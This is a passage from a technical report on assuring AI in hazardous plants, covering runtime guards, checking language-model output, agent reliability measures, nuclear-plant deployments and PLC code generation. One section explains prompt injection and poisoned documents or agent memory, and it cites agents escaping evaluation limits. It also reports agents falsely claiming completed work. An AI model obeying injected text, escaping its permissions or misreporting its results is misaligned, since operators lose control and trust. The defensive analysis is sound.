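*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) claims that Simplex ensures proper control of the plant even if the advanced controller has bugs. A good guard would make the AI's reliability irrelevant only if engineers know the safe region, the guard is independent of the AI, a fallback is available, and demands on the guard are rare.

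Knowledge of the safe region can go out of date even while the guard's software works as designed. If the reactor's pipes foul and the fallback needs six minutes instead of four to stop a temperature rise, a guard that acts at 90 °C lets the temperature reach 104 °C.

A guard that uses the same temperature sensor as the AI is exposed to the same sensor errors. If the sensor reads 6 °C too low, the guard will not act until the true temperature is 96 °C, and the reactor then reaches 106 °C.

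The fallback also has to be able to handle the fault that has occurred. An ordinary temperature controller can replace an AI that sets the cooling valve badly, but neither can restore the flow if the only pump has stopped. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that engineers don't have to verify the fallback controller in advance. Software can check each command sequence before the plant uses it, and keep a previously checked one in reserve. In the paper's case study, neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands to groups of F-16 aircraft, but the design provably prevented collisions.

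Even if the other three conditions hold, the AI's reliability determines how often the guard must act. If the AI causes ten excursions a year and the guard fails once in 100 demands, there are 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 hazardous events a year, 100 times the reactor's target.

| AI-caused excursions | Hazardous events if the guard fails once in 100 demands | Guard failures allowed by the target |
|---|---|---|
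| 10 a year | one in 10 years | 1 in 10,000 demands |
| 1 a year | one in 100 years | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 years | one in 1,000 years | 1 in 100 |

More than one demand a year also means that the guard's SIL depends on its rate of dangerous failures per hour. Suppose the guard fails only through hidden hardware faults and staff test it once a year. An average probability of failure on demand of one in 100 then corresponds to one dangerous failure in 50 years, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is SIL 1. The target of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ an hour requires SIL 2.

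With ten excursions a year, the next excursion would usually reveal a hidden fault in the guard before the annual test did. The reactor could therefore have a hazardous event about every 50 years, still 20 times the tolerable rate. The earlier multiplication gives one every ten years because it uses a constant probability of failure per demand. That is appropriate for a systematic fault, such as a guard that cannot recognise one excursion in 100.

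Hobbs and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say that with a guard, engineers don't need to repeat the safety verification whenever the main controller changes, but they still need some confidence in that controller. If a new version caused ten times as many excursions, hazardous events would also increase tenfold, even though the guard's design had not changed.

### Unnecessary interventions

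A guard can also intervene too often. If its users switch it off as a result, it fails every time it is needed. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, though this was an opinion, not a count of pilots who did so.

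In a 1995 study of how late an automatic ground-collision avoidance system could act, pilots flew towards the ground and recovered when they reached their limit of comfort. The designers concluded from the results that an intervention would not be a nuisance if less than 1.5 seconds remained before recovery became impossible. Pilots can select smaller safety margins for low flying, but this gives them less protection.

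The reactor's guard has to act much earlier because cooling is slow. If the AI saves energy by running the reactor at 88 °C, a harmless fluctuation of 2 °C will trigger an intervention. If the fallback is a complete shutdown and each restart has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a runaway, ten unnecessary shutdowns a year would use up the limit of 0.001 runaways a year. A milder response would be to hand the valve to an ordinary temperature controller and keep shutdown in reserve.

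### Handing over to a person

Where no conventional replacement exists, Adelard expect the fallback to be a person. The switching margin then has to include the takeover time, which runs from the guard's warning until the person has the process under control. The reactor operator described earlier needs 18 minutes to diagnose a disturbance and restore the cooling. With one minute for detection, the margin becomes 2 °C/min × 19 min = 38 °C. The guard would then have to act at 62 °C, and the reactor might always run hotter than that in normal operation.

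Faster systems may leave no useful time for a takeover. Three radio calls did not wake the unconscious F-16 pilot. Bloomfield and Rushby recount the fatal collision between an Uber self-driving car and a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her and never predicted her path. Even a warning at first detection would have given a person less than six seconds to look, understand and act.

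Average takeover times can be misleading too. If one takeover in 20 takes longer than the margin allows, the human fallback fails on 5% of demands, five times as often as a guard that fails once in 100. A plant should measure the slow cases in a simulator, with operators who are busy with other work when the warning comes. It is safer for an automatic fallback to stabilise the reactor first, so that the operator can take over without a deadline.

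### Layered defences or a trustworthy AI

Bloomfield and Rushby argue for trusting AI components as little as possible, because nobody understands them well enough to assure them conventionally. They would surround the AI with simpler systems, ending with a conventional guard that engineers can fully assure.

A model for guards and fallbacks around an AI component is the nuclear power station. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if both fail. The limitation system makes disruptive and expensive shutdowns rarer, but the shutdown system provides the assurance of safety.

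At the reactor, a limitation system that corrected 99% of the AI's ten excursions a year would leave the shutdown system with one demand every ten years. If the shutdown system failed once in 100 demands, the reactor would meet its target. Multiplying the failure rates this way assumes that the two systems fail independently, which Bloomfield and Rushby call naive because some situations are difficult for every system. If the shutdown system failed on one in ten of the excursions that the limitation system missed, the reactor would have a hazardous event every 100 years.

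Bloomfield and Rushby describe an opposing view, that engineers must make the AI itself trustworthy through careful development, analysis and testing. This view is strongest where safety depends on perception. A guard that checks a driverless car's planned path against the AI's own picture of the road cannot protect a pedestrian the AI has not detected. A conventional guard with its own radar avoids this dependence, but its responses are crude. In tests by the American Automobile Association, automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. With better perception, a car could recognise danger earlier and avoid sudden braking.

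Bloomfield and Rushby reply that nobody can yet assure such perception to the level needed. Methods that guarantee stable answers when the input changes slightly have not scaled to a car's object detector, and a stable answer can still be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby accept AI-based safety layers as a way to reduce demands on a conventional guard, and see the two views as ends of a spectrum.

The reactor suits this approach because ordinary instruments can measure temperature and flow. If 299 trials without a failure showed that the guard fails at most once in 100 demands, engineers would need only about 30 plant-years without an excursion to show that the AI meets its own limit of one every ten years, instead of the 3,000 needed for a controller with no guard. Ten similar plants could provide the 30 plant-years in three years. An AI component that looks for cracks in radiographs may have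 no conventional instrument to check the same image, so much more of the evidence has to come from testing the AI itself.

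## Connecting generative AI to conventional software and plant data

The generative models discussed here are mostly large language models, which produce text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. On their own, they cannot read a temperature, find the current edition of a manual or move a valve. Conventional software does these things for them and can also check their output before anyone uses it. Pan and colleagues cite experiments with deliberately injected faults in which an agent's reliability depended on both the model and the software around it.

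### One request from question to log

Suppose a partly blocked line cuts the cooling flow at the example reactor by a fifth. The operator asks an assistant how far to lower the feed rate, normally ten tonnes an hour, to keep the temperature steady until someone clears the line. An ordinary program called the orchestrator passes the request from one part of the system to the next.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that many models do worse when someone rephrases an instruction without changing its meaning. If operators choose equipment and tasks from a fixed list on a form, the wording varies less and they cannot ask about a reactor that does not exist.

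The orchestrator then searches the manuals and the historian, the database that stores the plant's past readings, in a step called retrieval. The search may return an out-of-date procedure, as in the earlier maintenance example, or a flow reading from ten minutes ago. A document register can limit the search to current editions, and a time-stamp check can reject old readings. If the search misses an important page, the error is harder to notice because the results can still look complete.

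The model receives the question, the passages and the readings, and drafts an answer, such as advice to lower the feed to nine tonnes an hour, with a citation to a page of the manual. The page or the figure may be made up. Software can confirm that the page exists and contains the quoted words, and the orchestrator can copy readings to the screen straight from the historian so the model cannot alter them. Neither measure shows that the passage supports the advice. If the passages don't contain an answer, the best output is a statement to that effect, which Pan and colleagues would count as a success.

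The model tests its proposal by issuing a tool call, a structured request that conventional software carries out. Here, the call runs a simulator to predict the temperature at the new feed rate. The model may name the wrong tool or give the rate in kilograms instead of tonnes. A format check compares the request with a list of permitted tools, fields and units, and a limit check tests whether the rate is between, say, four and ten tonnes an hour. A rate of nine tonnes an hour passes both checks but is too high for a reactor that has lost a fifth of its cooling.

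The simulation reveals this mistake by predicting that the temperature will keep rising. The orchestrator rejects the draft and returns the prediction to the model, which then proposes 7.5 tonnes. With this amount, the simulation predicts a steady temperature. The simulation can also be wrong, for example if it uses a faulty flow reading or assumes the pipes are clean. Comparing its recent predictions with the actual temperature may reveal such errors.

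The operator sees the proposal, its sources and the predicted temperature, then decides whether to approve it. An operator who approves it types the new feed rate into the ordinary control system, whose own limits would block a typing error such as 75. The assistant has no connection that would let it change the feed rate. The operator may still approve a bad proposal, as the earlier experiments on advice showed.

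Finally, the orchestrator logs the request. Pan and colleagues want such a log to link the system's configuration to the information it retrieved, the tools it used, the permissions it checked, any human intervention and the outcome. The orchestrator should record these events directly, because a model's own account of them can be false. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study of ten models in one agent program, in which three quarters of failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

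### Errors over many steps

If a task has 20 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and any failure spoils the result, the whole task succeeds with probability

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

For the task to succeed 99% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 2,000 attempts. Software checks can achieve much of this improvement without a better model. If they catch and correct nine in ten errors at each step, the failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the task succeeds 98% of the time.

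The multiplication assumes that failures are independent and never repaired, and neither assumption fits AI agents well. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 programming tasks. The typical run had between 33 and 166 steps, depending on the model. At 99% reliability per step, the formula would predict a success rate of 72% for 33 steps and 19% for 166, but the models' scores had little relation to the number of steps. One likely reason is that agents can run tests as they work and fix some of their own mistakes. Longer runs are therefore not always less reliable, but errors are likely to accumulate in a plant where intermediate results cannot be tested.

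### Generate, then check

Checking complete drafts can also make an unreliable model useful. Let e be the share of drafts that are wrong, c the share of wrong drafts that a checker rejects, and f the share of right drafts that it rejects by mistake. The share of accepted drafts that are wrong is then

e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

The table uses e = 10% and f = 5%. Its last column applies the result to the reactor's assistant, assuming, as before, that operators catch 95% of wrong advice. It also assumes that the orchestrator requests a new draft after each rejection.

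| Wrong drafts rejected | Accepted drafts that are wrong | Average time between runaways |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.12% | about 8,600 years |
| 90% | 1.2% | about 870 years |
| 50% | 5.5% | about 180 years |
| 0% | 10.5% | about 95 years |

With the best checker, the reactor easily meets its target of at most one runaway in 1,000 years, even though the model is wrong one time in ten. But the errors that pass a good check are probably the plausible ones, which operators are less likely to notice. If operators caught only half of them, the reactor would have a runaway about every 860 years and narrowly miss its target. The checker in the bottom row is worse than having no checker, because it rejects only correct drafts.

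Allowing repeated attempts can also let more wrong answers past a checker. Suppose the model always gets the same tenth of questions wrong but words its answer differently each time, so that each wrong draft has an independent 1% chance of passing the best checker. If the orchestrator allows ten drafts, a wrong one passes on nearly 10% of those questions, and about 1% of all accepted answers are wrong. If it allows only two, about 0.2% of accepted answers are wrong, and the operator receives no advice on most of the questions the model cannot answer.

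Generating proposals with AI and then checking them works when checking is easier than generating and the check covers the errors that matter. A safe combination of feed rate, pump speed and valve position may be hard to find among a trillion possibilities, but a simulator can test one proposal in seconds. A summary of 200 alarms is harder to check, because someone has to read all 200 to confirm that it omits nothing important, and the summary was supposed to save that work.

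An easy check is of little use if it misses the dangerous errors. The feed rate of nine tonnes passed the format and limit checks. A proposal based on a faulty flow reading would also pass a check by a simulator that uses the same reading.

Vrdoljak and colleagues show how much a good checker can add. Their 100 tasks come from engineers in the network of Toptal, a company that supplies freelance experts. Each task has an automatic grader and a solution by its author. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks on all five runs for 15 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for nine. But Opus earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. A user who can recognise a correct result would therefore do better to run Opus five times and keep the best attempt, while a user with no checker has more reason to choose Astra. Toptal selected tasks that are difficult for current models, so success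 rates on ordinary work would probably be higher.

These graders are unusually good because each task's author had already solved it. Vrdoljak and colleagues also tested the graders. Each had to give full marks to the author's solution and none to unchanged code. For 35 tasks, the grader also had to accept different but valid solutions, and for 30 it had to reject solutions designed to cheat. A plant could test its checker in the same way, with proposals that engineers know are good or bad. To show with 95% confidence that the checker rejects at least 99% of bad proposals, the engineers would need to see it reject 299 in a row.

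A second language model can check the first one's output when no conventional test exists, but its judgements need checking too. *Into the Unknown* (2026) had two models grade research submissions four times each. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times to 86.5% of the submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 to 57.7%. The paper cautions that this agreement does not show the grades were accurate. A checker that rejected every submission, for example, would be perfectly consistent. If the checker and the generator are copies of one model, they may also make the same mistake.

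### Measuring the reliability of agents

Most tests of AI agents report the share of tasks completed in a single run. Rabanser and colleagues instead proposed 12 measures in four groups, adapted from safety-critical engineering, and applied them to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

| Group | What it measures | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, use the same kinds of action in the same order, and cost about the same | Results varied between runs for all models |
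| Robustness | Whether success survives faulty tools, changed data formats and rephrased instructions | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but rephrasing still hurt many |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to success | Confidence matched average success better in newer models, but did not reliably single out failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | Newer models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

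An agent's consistency can be scored separately from its accuracy. If p is the share of runs in which an agent completes a given task, the task's score is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task the agent completes in every run or in none scores 1, and one it completes in three runs out of five scores 0.04. Two agents that are each right 60% of the time can therefore have very different scores. If an agent always fails on the same 40% of tasks, engineers can find those tasks and avoid assigning them to the agent, but they cannot do this if the failures change from run to run. An agent that fails every task in every run also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

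Measures of predictability can mislead in a similar way. An agent that claims 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its average success, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. A reactor operator needs that information more than an accurate average, and Rabanser and colleagues found less consistent progress in providing it. On one of their two test sets, some of the newest models were worse than older ones at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

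They ran every task five times. One set had 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web, and the other had 26 airline customer-service tasks. They excluded another 24 airline tasks because of errors such as wrong answer keys. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the general ones, while accuracy rose steadily on both. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

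Neither test set resembles a chemical plant, and Rabanser and colleagues used only one agent program for each, so other programs could produce different results. The overall score is an average of the first three groups, and weighting them equally is a matter of judgement. Safety is left out of the score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

Tests of newer models also show large differences between runs. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents on programming in a game engine, the success rate was about 31 percentage points lower when an agent had to succeed in all five attempts than when one success was enough. *NIBench* (2026) tested how well two models judged whether brain-imaging evidence supported various claims. Both had the same accuracy, but Claude Opus 5.5 was too certain 18 times and too cautious 11 times, while GPT-6 Astra was too certain seven times and too cautious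 22 times. Plant operators who compared only accuracy would miss this difference, which matters because an overconfident diagnosis and an unnecessary "don't know" have different consequences during a cooling disturbance.

### Variation, updates and delay

Lowering a setting called temperature makes a language model's choice of words less random. At zero, the model always chooses the most likely word, but its answers can still vary. Rabanser and colleagues explain that rounding depends on the order of calculations, which can change with the load on the supplier's computers. A tiny rounding difference may change one word, and the rest of the answer then depends on that word. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that controls both sources of variation and fixes the agent's plan, to find out how much of the unreliability comes from chance.

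The earlier count of 299 trials for the reactor's assistant still holds despite this variation. If engineers draw disturbances from those the plant will meet and run each once, the failure rate they measure already includes the model's randomness. But because of the variation, engineers cannot approve the answer to a particular question in advance and expect to see it again, and they may be unable to reproduce a failure they want to investigate. Where the best answer is already known, as with an emergency procedure, conventional software can display the approved text.

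A supplier that hosts the model may also replace it without telling the plant. Regular test questions can reveal the change, but slowly. If an update raised the error rate from 1% to 3%, a nightly test of 100 new questions would find three errors on average instead of one. An unchanged model would also make three or more errors on about one night in 13, so engineers would need several nights of results to be confident of a change. It is more dependable to run a fixed copy of the model on site, or to have a contract that forbids changes without notice. In either case, the log should record the model version. The retesting that Pan and colleagues call for after a change also applies to the searchable documents, so a new set of manuals can require new tests.

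Checks take time as well. Suppose each draft and simulation at the reactor takes 50 seconds, and the checker rejects 14% of drafts, as the best one in the table would. An operator who needs 18 of the 20 minutes to diagnose and correct a disturbance unaided can wait at most two minutes for the assistant before starting. Only two drafts fit into that time, so about one request in 48 would be answered too late. The orchestrator should stop at a fixed time and tell the operator that it has no advice. Engineers should count these cases as failures, which an average response time would not reveal. Rabanser and colleagues found that computing effort varied widely between runs of the same task, especially on the general-assistant tasks.

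### Malicious instructions in retrieved text

A language model receives its instructions and the retrieved documents as one stream of text, so it may follow a sentence in a document as if the operator had written it. Attackers exploit this by hiding commands in web pages, emails or manuals, a technique called prompt injection. Pan and colleagues also cite research in which attackers planted false passages in the documents a system searches, or false entries in the memory an agent keeps between tasks.

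The generate-and-check arithmetic does not apply to attacks, because an attacker can design errors to pass the checker. A checker that rejects 99% of ordinary errors might accept all of these. Even if each malicious attempt had only a 1% chance of passing, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their measures, so a high reliability score is not evidence that a system can resist them.

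Conventional software can limit the damage by giving the model few permissions. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its access as if it were an untrusted service account. At the reactor, the assistant's account could only read the historian and run the simulator. A separate program, which the model could not change, would check each tool call against these permissions. Pan and colleagues cite incidents in 2026 in which AI agents under evaluation escaped their intended limits and affected real systems, which showed why permissions must be enforced outside the model.

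Permissions cannot stop a misleading sentence from reaching the operator. If a passage planted in a document leads the assistant to report that the high-temperature alarm is faulty, the software has no tool call to block or number to check against a limit. The plant's owner can reduce this risk by controlling who may add documents to the collection the assistant searches, and by keeping alarms on a separate screen that the assistant cannot alter.

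### The December 2025 guidance

Nine cyber security agencies from seven countries, led by CISA and ASD's ACSC, addressed these risks in the guidance on AI in operational technology mentioned earlier. They ask owners of critical infrastructure to understand AI's risks, decide whether a plant needs it, govern and test it, and keep it under the control of people and fail-safe mechanisms. They also advise owners to consider first whether an established technology would do the job.

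The guidance places AI uses on the Purdue model, a common way of dividing a plant's networks into levels.

| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or help to maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Control systems for one process | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
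| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian | Predicting maintenance needs and making recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve work processes, and analysis of plant data |

Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data that the plant has exported. The agencies prefer the plant to push data out to the AI, through one-way transfers where possible, so that the AI has no permanent connection into the control network. An attacker who took over the AI could then read the exported data but would have no ready-made path to the valves. The reactor's assistant fits this design because it reads a copy of the historian and the operator enters any change by hand, but the copy may be slightly out of date.

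The agencies also expect plants to be able to run without the AI. Owners should set performance and safety thresholds below which the system reverts to conventional automation or manual control. They should also add the AI's possible failures to their safety procedures and incident plans, and limit active control by AI without a person in the loop. Staff should keep their manual skills and learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate sensor. Testing should begin away from the live plant and move to realistic equipment before production.

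The agencies also advise owners to demand details from suppliers about any AI in a product, including where its model runs, and to ask whether it can work without a constant internet connection. Contracts should let the owner switch AI features off and control whether the supplier may train on plant data. Suppliers should also report any sign that the AI can give improper advice. Logs should distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines.

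The agencies' firmest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and invented facts could mislead operators. This clearly rules out a language model that decides when to shut down the reactor, but it is less clear whether it rules out the assistant that suggests a feed rate during a cooling disturbance, especially if the operator accepts every suggestion. A cautious owner would let the assistant find procedures and readings during a disturbance, and rely on written procedures or conventional software to propose the response.

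*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) took a similar position eight months earlier. The briefing came from a working group that included staff of the control equipment suppliers ABB, Honeywell and Schneider Electric, and is not an official position of its publisher, the International Society of Automation. It rejects autonomous generative AI in the most critical control systems and instead requires a person to act as "command broker" and decide on each action. It accepts autonomous machine learning in the same systems on the grounds that such models are deterministic and therefore testable.

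Formal verification works for some small neural networks but not for large language models, which is a better basis for that distinction than determinism. A small network that always chooses the same wrong valve position is deterministic, but its errors are still dangerous.

A command broker does not guarantee safety either. In one of the briefing's illustrative cases, an operator follows an AI assistant's advice about how much power a vehicle-charging station may draw, but the advice is based on a wrong forecast. The chargers overload the line that supplies them, and the area loses power. The briefing proposes a conventional remedy of software checks and regular queries of the grid's live data, which would have alerted the operator sooner.

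## Trials of generative AI in engineering and plant operation

Nuclear power plants use generative AI to search their documents. Researchers have used it to command laboratory and production equipment and to write code for industrial controllers. The clearest error rates come from simulations, while accounts from working plants mostly describe the time staff save.

### Document search at nuclear plants

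In November 2024 Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), which runs the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, announced the first on-site use of generative AI at an American nuclear plant. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) reports that the tool finds and summarizes technical documents. PG&E and the supplier, Atomic Canyon, introduced it in stages. Staff first searched only public regulatory records, and PG&E planned to add the plant's own procedures and reports in late 2025. The software runs on computers at the plant with no cloud connection, so internal documents stay on site.

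A separate search model represents text as numbers, so it can match a question to passages with a similar meaning even if the words differ. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*, Atomic Canyon trained this model on about 53 million pages of regulatory records because commercial models had struggled with nuclear terms.

PG&E estimates that staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching for documents. Neither account measures how much of this time the tool saves or how often its summaries are wrong. If an average search takes half an hour, staff make 30,000 searches a year. If the tool misled them in 1% of these, that would be 300 mistakes a year. If staff checked the original documents and noticed 95% of the mistakes, they would still miss 15 a year.

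Atomic Canyon's chief executive told The Markup that the tool carries little risk because staff can return to their old methods if it fails to find something. Staff can do so only if they notice the failure, and incomplete results can look complete. The tool cannot change the original documents, and PG&E says the tool does not make decisions. A state-appointed safety committee looked into the tool on two visits and had no safety concerns.

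In August 2026 Atomic Canyon (2026) made a similar assistant, NIVA, available to nuclear plants across North America after a six-month pilot. It answers questions with citations and finds reports of relevant events at other plants. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports that NIVA covers the industry's shared knowledge, while the Diablo Canyon software connects to one plant's own records. NIVA's troubleshooting function, still in development, would be closer to the example reactor's assistant because staff would consult it about technical problems.

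Adoption has been fast. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes a report in IEEE Spectrum that AI tools were offered at nearly all 94 American reactors in 2026 and accepted at most of them. This shows demand for the tools but doesn't establish that their answers are accurate. Better evidence may come from the benchmarks for nuclear AI that Atomic Canyon is developing with Idaho National Laboratory, as reported in the American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks*.

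Generative AI can also draft documents. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* describes a test in which the US Department of Energy used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application. The AI took one day, while a team of people usually takes four to six weeks. This comparison measures speed, and someone still has to check the application, which would take 52 hours at 15 minutes per page.

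Advice based on a simulation may be better than advice from a language model alone. *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models* (Xia, Weyrich et al., 2026) describes agents that run simulated experiments before recommending settings for a pharmaceutical process. Users rated their answers as more correct and more helpful than answers without simulation. A plant operator would learn more from how often the recommended settings work, because users may also give high ratings to advice that is convincing but wrong.

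### Diagnosing alarms

Nuclearn (2026), another supplier to the nuclear industry, sells a tool that helps engineers diagnose equipment alarms. It combines sensor readings with maintenance records, operators' logs and procedures. The company reports that several nuclear plants use the tool and that it has significantly sped up response and diagnosis, but its announcement gives no figures.

Faster diagnosis can make a plant less safe if some of the diagnoses are wrong. Suppose a similar tool diagnoses each disturbance at the example reactor in two minutes, instead of the operator's 12. If the diagnosis is right, the operator takes another six minutes to restore the cooling, for a total of eight. If it is wrong, the operator spends six minutes on the wrong repair, then another 18 diagnosing and correcting the real fault. The total is then 26 minutes, which is too late because the runaway happens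 after 20.

If the tool is right 95% of the time and operators always follow it, the average response time falls from 18 minutes to about nine. But the reactor has two disturbances a year, and the tool misdiagnoses one in 20, which causes a runaway every ten years on average. A trial of an alarm tool should therefore count wrong diagnoses and late corrections as well as measure average response time.

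Training simulators would be a good place for such a trial. Nuclearn (2026) and the simulator company GSE Solutions later announced that they would link their products, and that Nuclearn would use simulator data to develop decision support for operators. These simulators could also run the planted-error tests described earlier.

### Language models that command equipment

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) tested language-model agents on a task similar to the example reactor's. The agents had to control the temperature of a small laboratory rig with two heaters while disturbances affected the heaters unequally. The researchers ran tests on both the real rig and a simulated copy. On the real rig, the commands came from OpenAI's models over the internet, so the control loop depended on a network connection.

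In each cycle, the agents had a fixed number of attempts to find a suitable action, after which the system applied the best one available. This limits how long the agents can deliberate, but the best available action may still be bad. A hazardous plant would need a conventional fallback for when the attempts run out. The experiment predates GPT-5.5 and the other language models released in 2026.

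In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), agents turned 50 written requests into sequences of operations for a modular production system. The system carried out 44 of the sequences (88%) and achieved their goals, while the other six failed. With so few cases, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 24%.

If a controller mishandled 12% of the example reactor's disturbances and nothing else intervened, the reactor would have a runaway about every four years. To meet the target, a guard could miss at most one in 240 of these errors. The comparison is harsh, because a failed production sequence may only leave a product unfinished, but it shows how much the reactor's safety would depend on the guard.

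*EmbodiedLab* (2026) gave seven agents 35 tasks in which they watched a laboratory bench through three cameras and operated a robot. It reported each agent's success rate and a separate score that gives partial credit for milestones reached in failed runs. Partial credit helps developers find where an agent goes wrong. It is less useful to a plant owner, because an agent could earn credit for nine harmless steps and then open the wrong valve.

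### Code for industrial controllers

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that repeatedly reads its inputs, runs a control program and updates its outputs. Each cycle is called a scan. Language models can write these programs from a description of the task. Adelard expect commercial products to contain more and more code written this way, so a plant could end up with such code even if its staff never ask a model to write any.

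*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 301 programming tasks by running each generated program beside a trusted reference program and comparing the outputs after every scan. GPT-5.5 produced 291 programs that compiled (translated into code a computer could run), but 37 of these failed when run, so 254 of the 301 programs (84%) were correct. Across all eight models, the success rate fell from 87% on tasks with the shortest reference programs to 49% on those with the longest.

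Some wrong outputs lasted only briefly, but even one brief error can do harm, as in the earlier crane example. In one program meant to shift four bits by one place, GPT-4o put the steps in the wrong order and copied the new bit into all four places. A later reset hid the mistake. Chen and colleagues examined 157 programs, written by five models, that compiled and ran but gave wrong outputs. Checking only the final output would have missed 98 of them.

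*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected generated programs to simulated equipment that moves machinery or handles materials. The sensor readings depended on what the program had already done, as they would in a real plant. The 100 tasks had 473 cases, which varied in starting states, response times and requests. GPT-5.5 wrote three programs for each task, without tools or a chance to correct them.

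Kim and colleagues scored safety separately from success because a program can finish its task and still break a safety rule. The table combines their results for GPT-5.5, using safety counts derived from their published percentages. The last column uses the earlier example, in which engineers install one new version of the reactor's code each year. It shows the share of unsafe programs that review and testing would have to catch, assuming that each one they missed would cause one runaway.

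| Tasks | Cases that succeeded | Cases that broke a safety rule | Unsafe programs that checks must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: one basic function | 84% | 0.9% | 89% |
| Medium: several functions in one job | 84% | 4.5% | 98% |
| Hard: separate jobs that share equipment | 25% | 41% | 99.8% |
| All | 63% | 17% | 99.4% |

The last column is only a rough guide because it treats the share of unsafe cases as the share of unsafe programs, although each program faced several cases. Many of the violations might be harmless at a real plant, and none involved a chemical reaction. Kim and colleagues had not compared the simulated equipment with measurements from real machines.

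### A wrong program that passed its proof

One of the *PLCWorld* tasks shows how a formal check can miss an error. A gripper holds a workpiece and must release it onto a receiver. According to the prompt, input X22 confirms that the receiver has the workpiece.

GPT-5.5 wrote the program as part of Agents4PLC, a workflow that generates code and then tries to prove that the code has certain properties. The program opens the gripper only when X22 is true, as if X22 meant that the receiver was ready. The workflow also generated the properties, and two of them contained the same misunderstanding, so the program satisfied them and passed.

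The proof did not include a model of the equipment, so it allowed X22 to be true at any time. In the simulated plant, X22 could become true only after the gripper opened, but the program waited for X22 before opening it. The gripper therefore stayed closed for all 1,600 scans in each of the three test cases, and Kim and colleagues recorded three failures with no safety violation.

The same mistake could be dangerous at the example reactor. If a program waited for a reading of cooling flow before opening the cooling valve, the valve would never open. An engineer who wrote the properties independently might have caught the mistake, and a simulation of the reactor would have caught it.

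Of the 100 programs from this workflow, 11 passed their property checks. Those 11 succeeded in 37 of 40 cases and broke no safety rules, and the gripper program seems to account for all three failures. The check timed out on another 69 programs, which succeeded in only 42% of cases. The programs that passed may have had easier tasks. Even if they did not, finding no violations in 11 programs would show only that fewer than about one in four such programs are unsafe, at 95% confidence.

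### Whether automatic checks help

Kim and colleagues tested four workflows that combine code generation with automatic checks, all using GPT-5.5. The workflows had overall success rates of 53% to 63%, compared with 61% for a single attempt without a workflow. None of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers had adapted the workflows to their benchmark and limited each workflow's computing budget, so the original versions might do better.

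Chen and colleagues had more success with a method called CycleGen. The model first writes tests, then five versions of the program. The software returns any version that does not compile to the model for repair, then selects the version that does best on the tests. Across the eight models, this raised the share of correct programs from 75% to 83%.

The gain for GPT-5.5 was smaller, from 254 correct programs to 261. Seven more programs compiled, but the number that compiled and then failed stayed at 37. One possible reason is that the same model writes both the program and its tests, so both can reflect the same misunderstanding. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

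A plant could test its own checks by planting faults in programs, but a check would have to catch about 500 in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it catches at least 99.4% of unsafe programs. Kim and colleagues tested *PLCWorld* itself in a similar way with 542 deliberately faulty programs, and it detected every one. However, they designed each fault to break a particular rule, so the result is weaker evidence that *PLCWorld* would detect faults nobody thought of.

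### Rapid gains and rare errors

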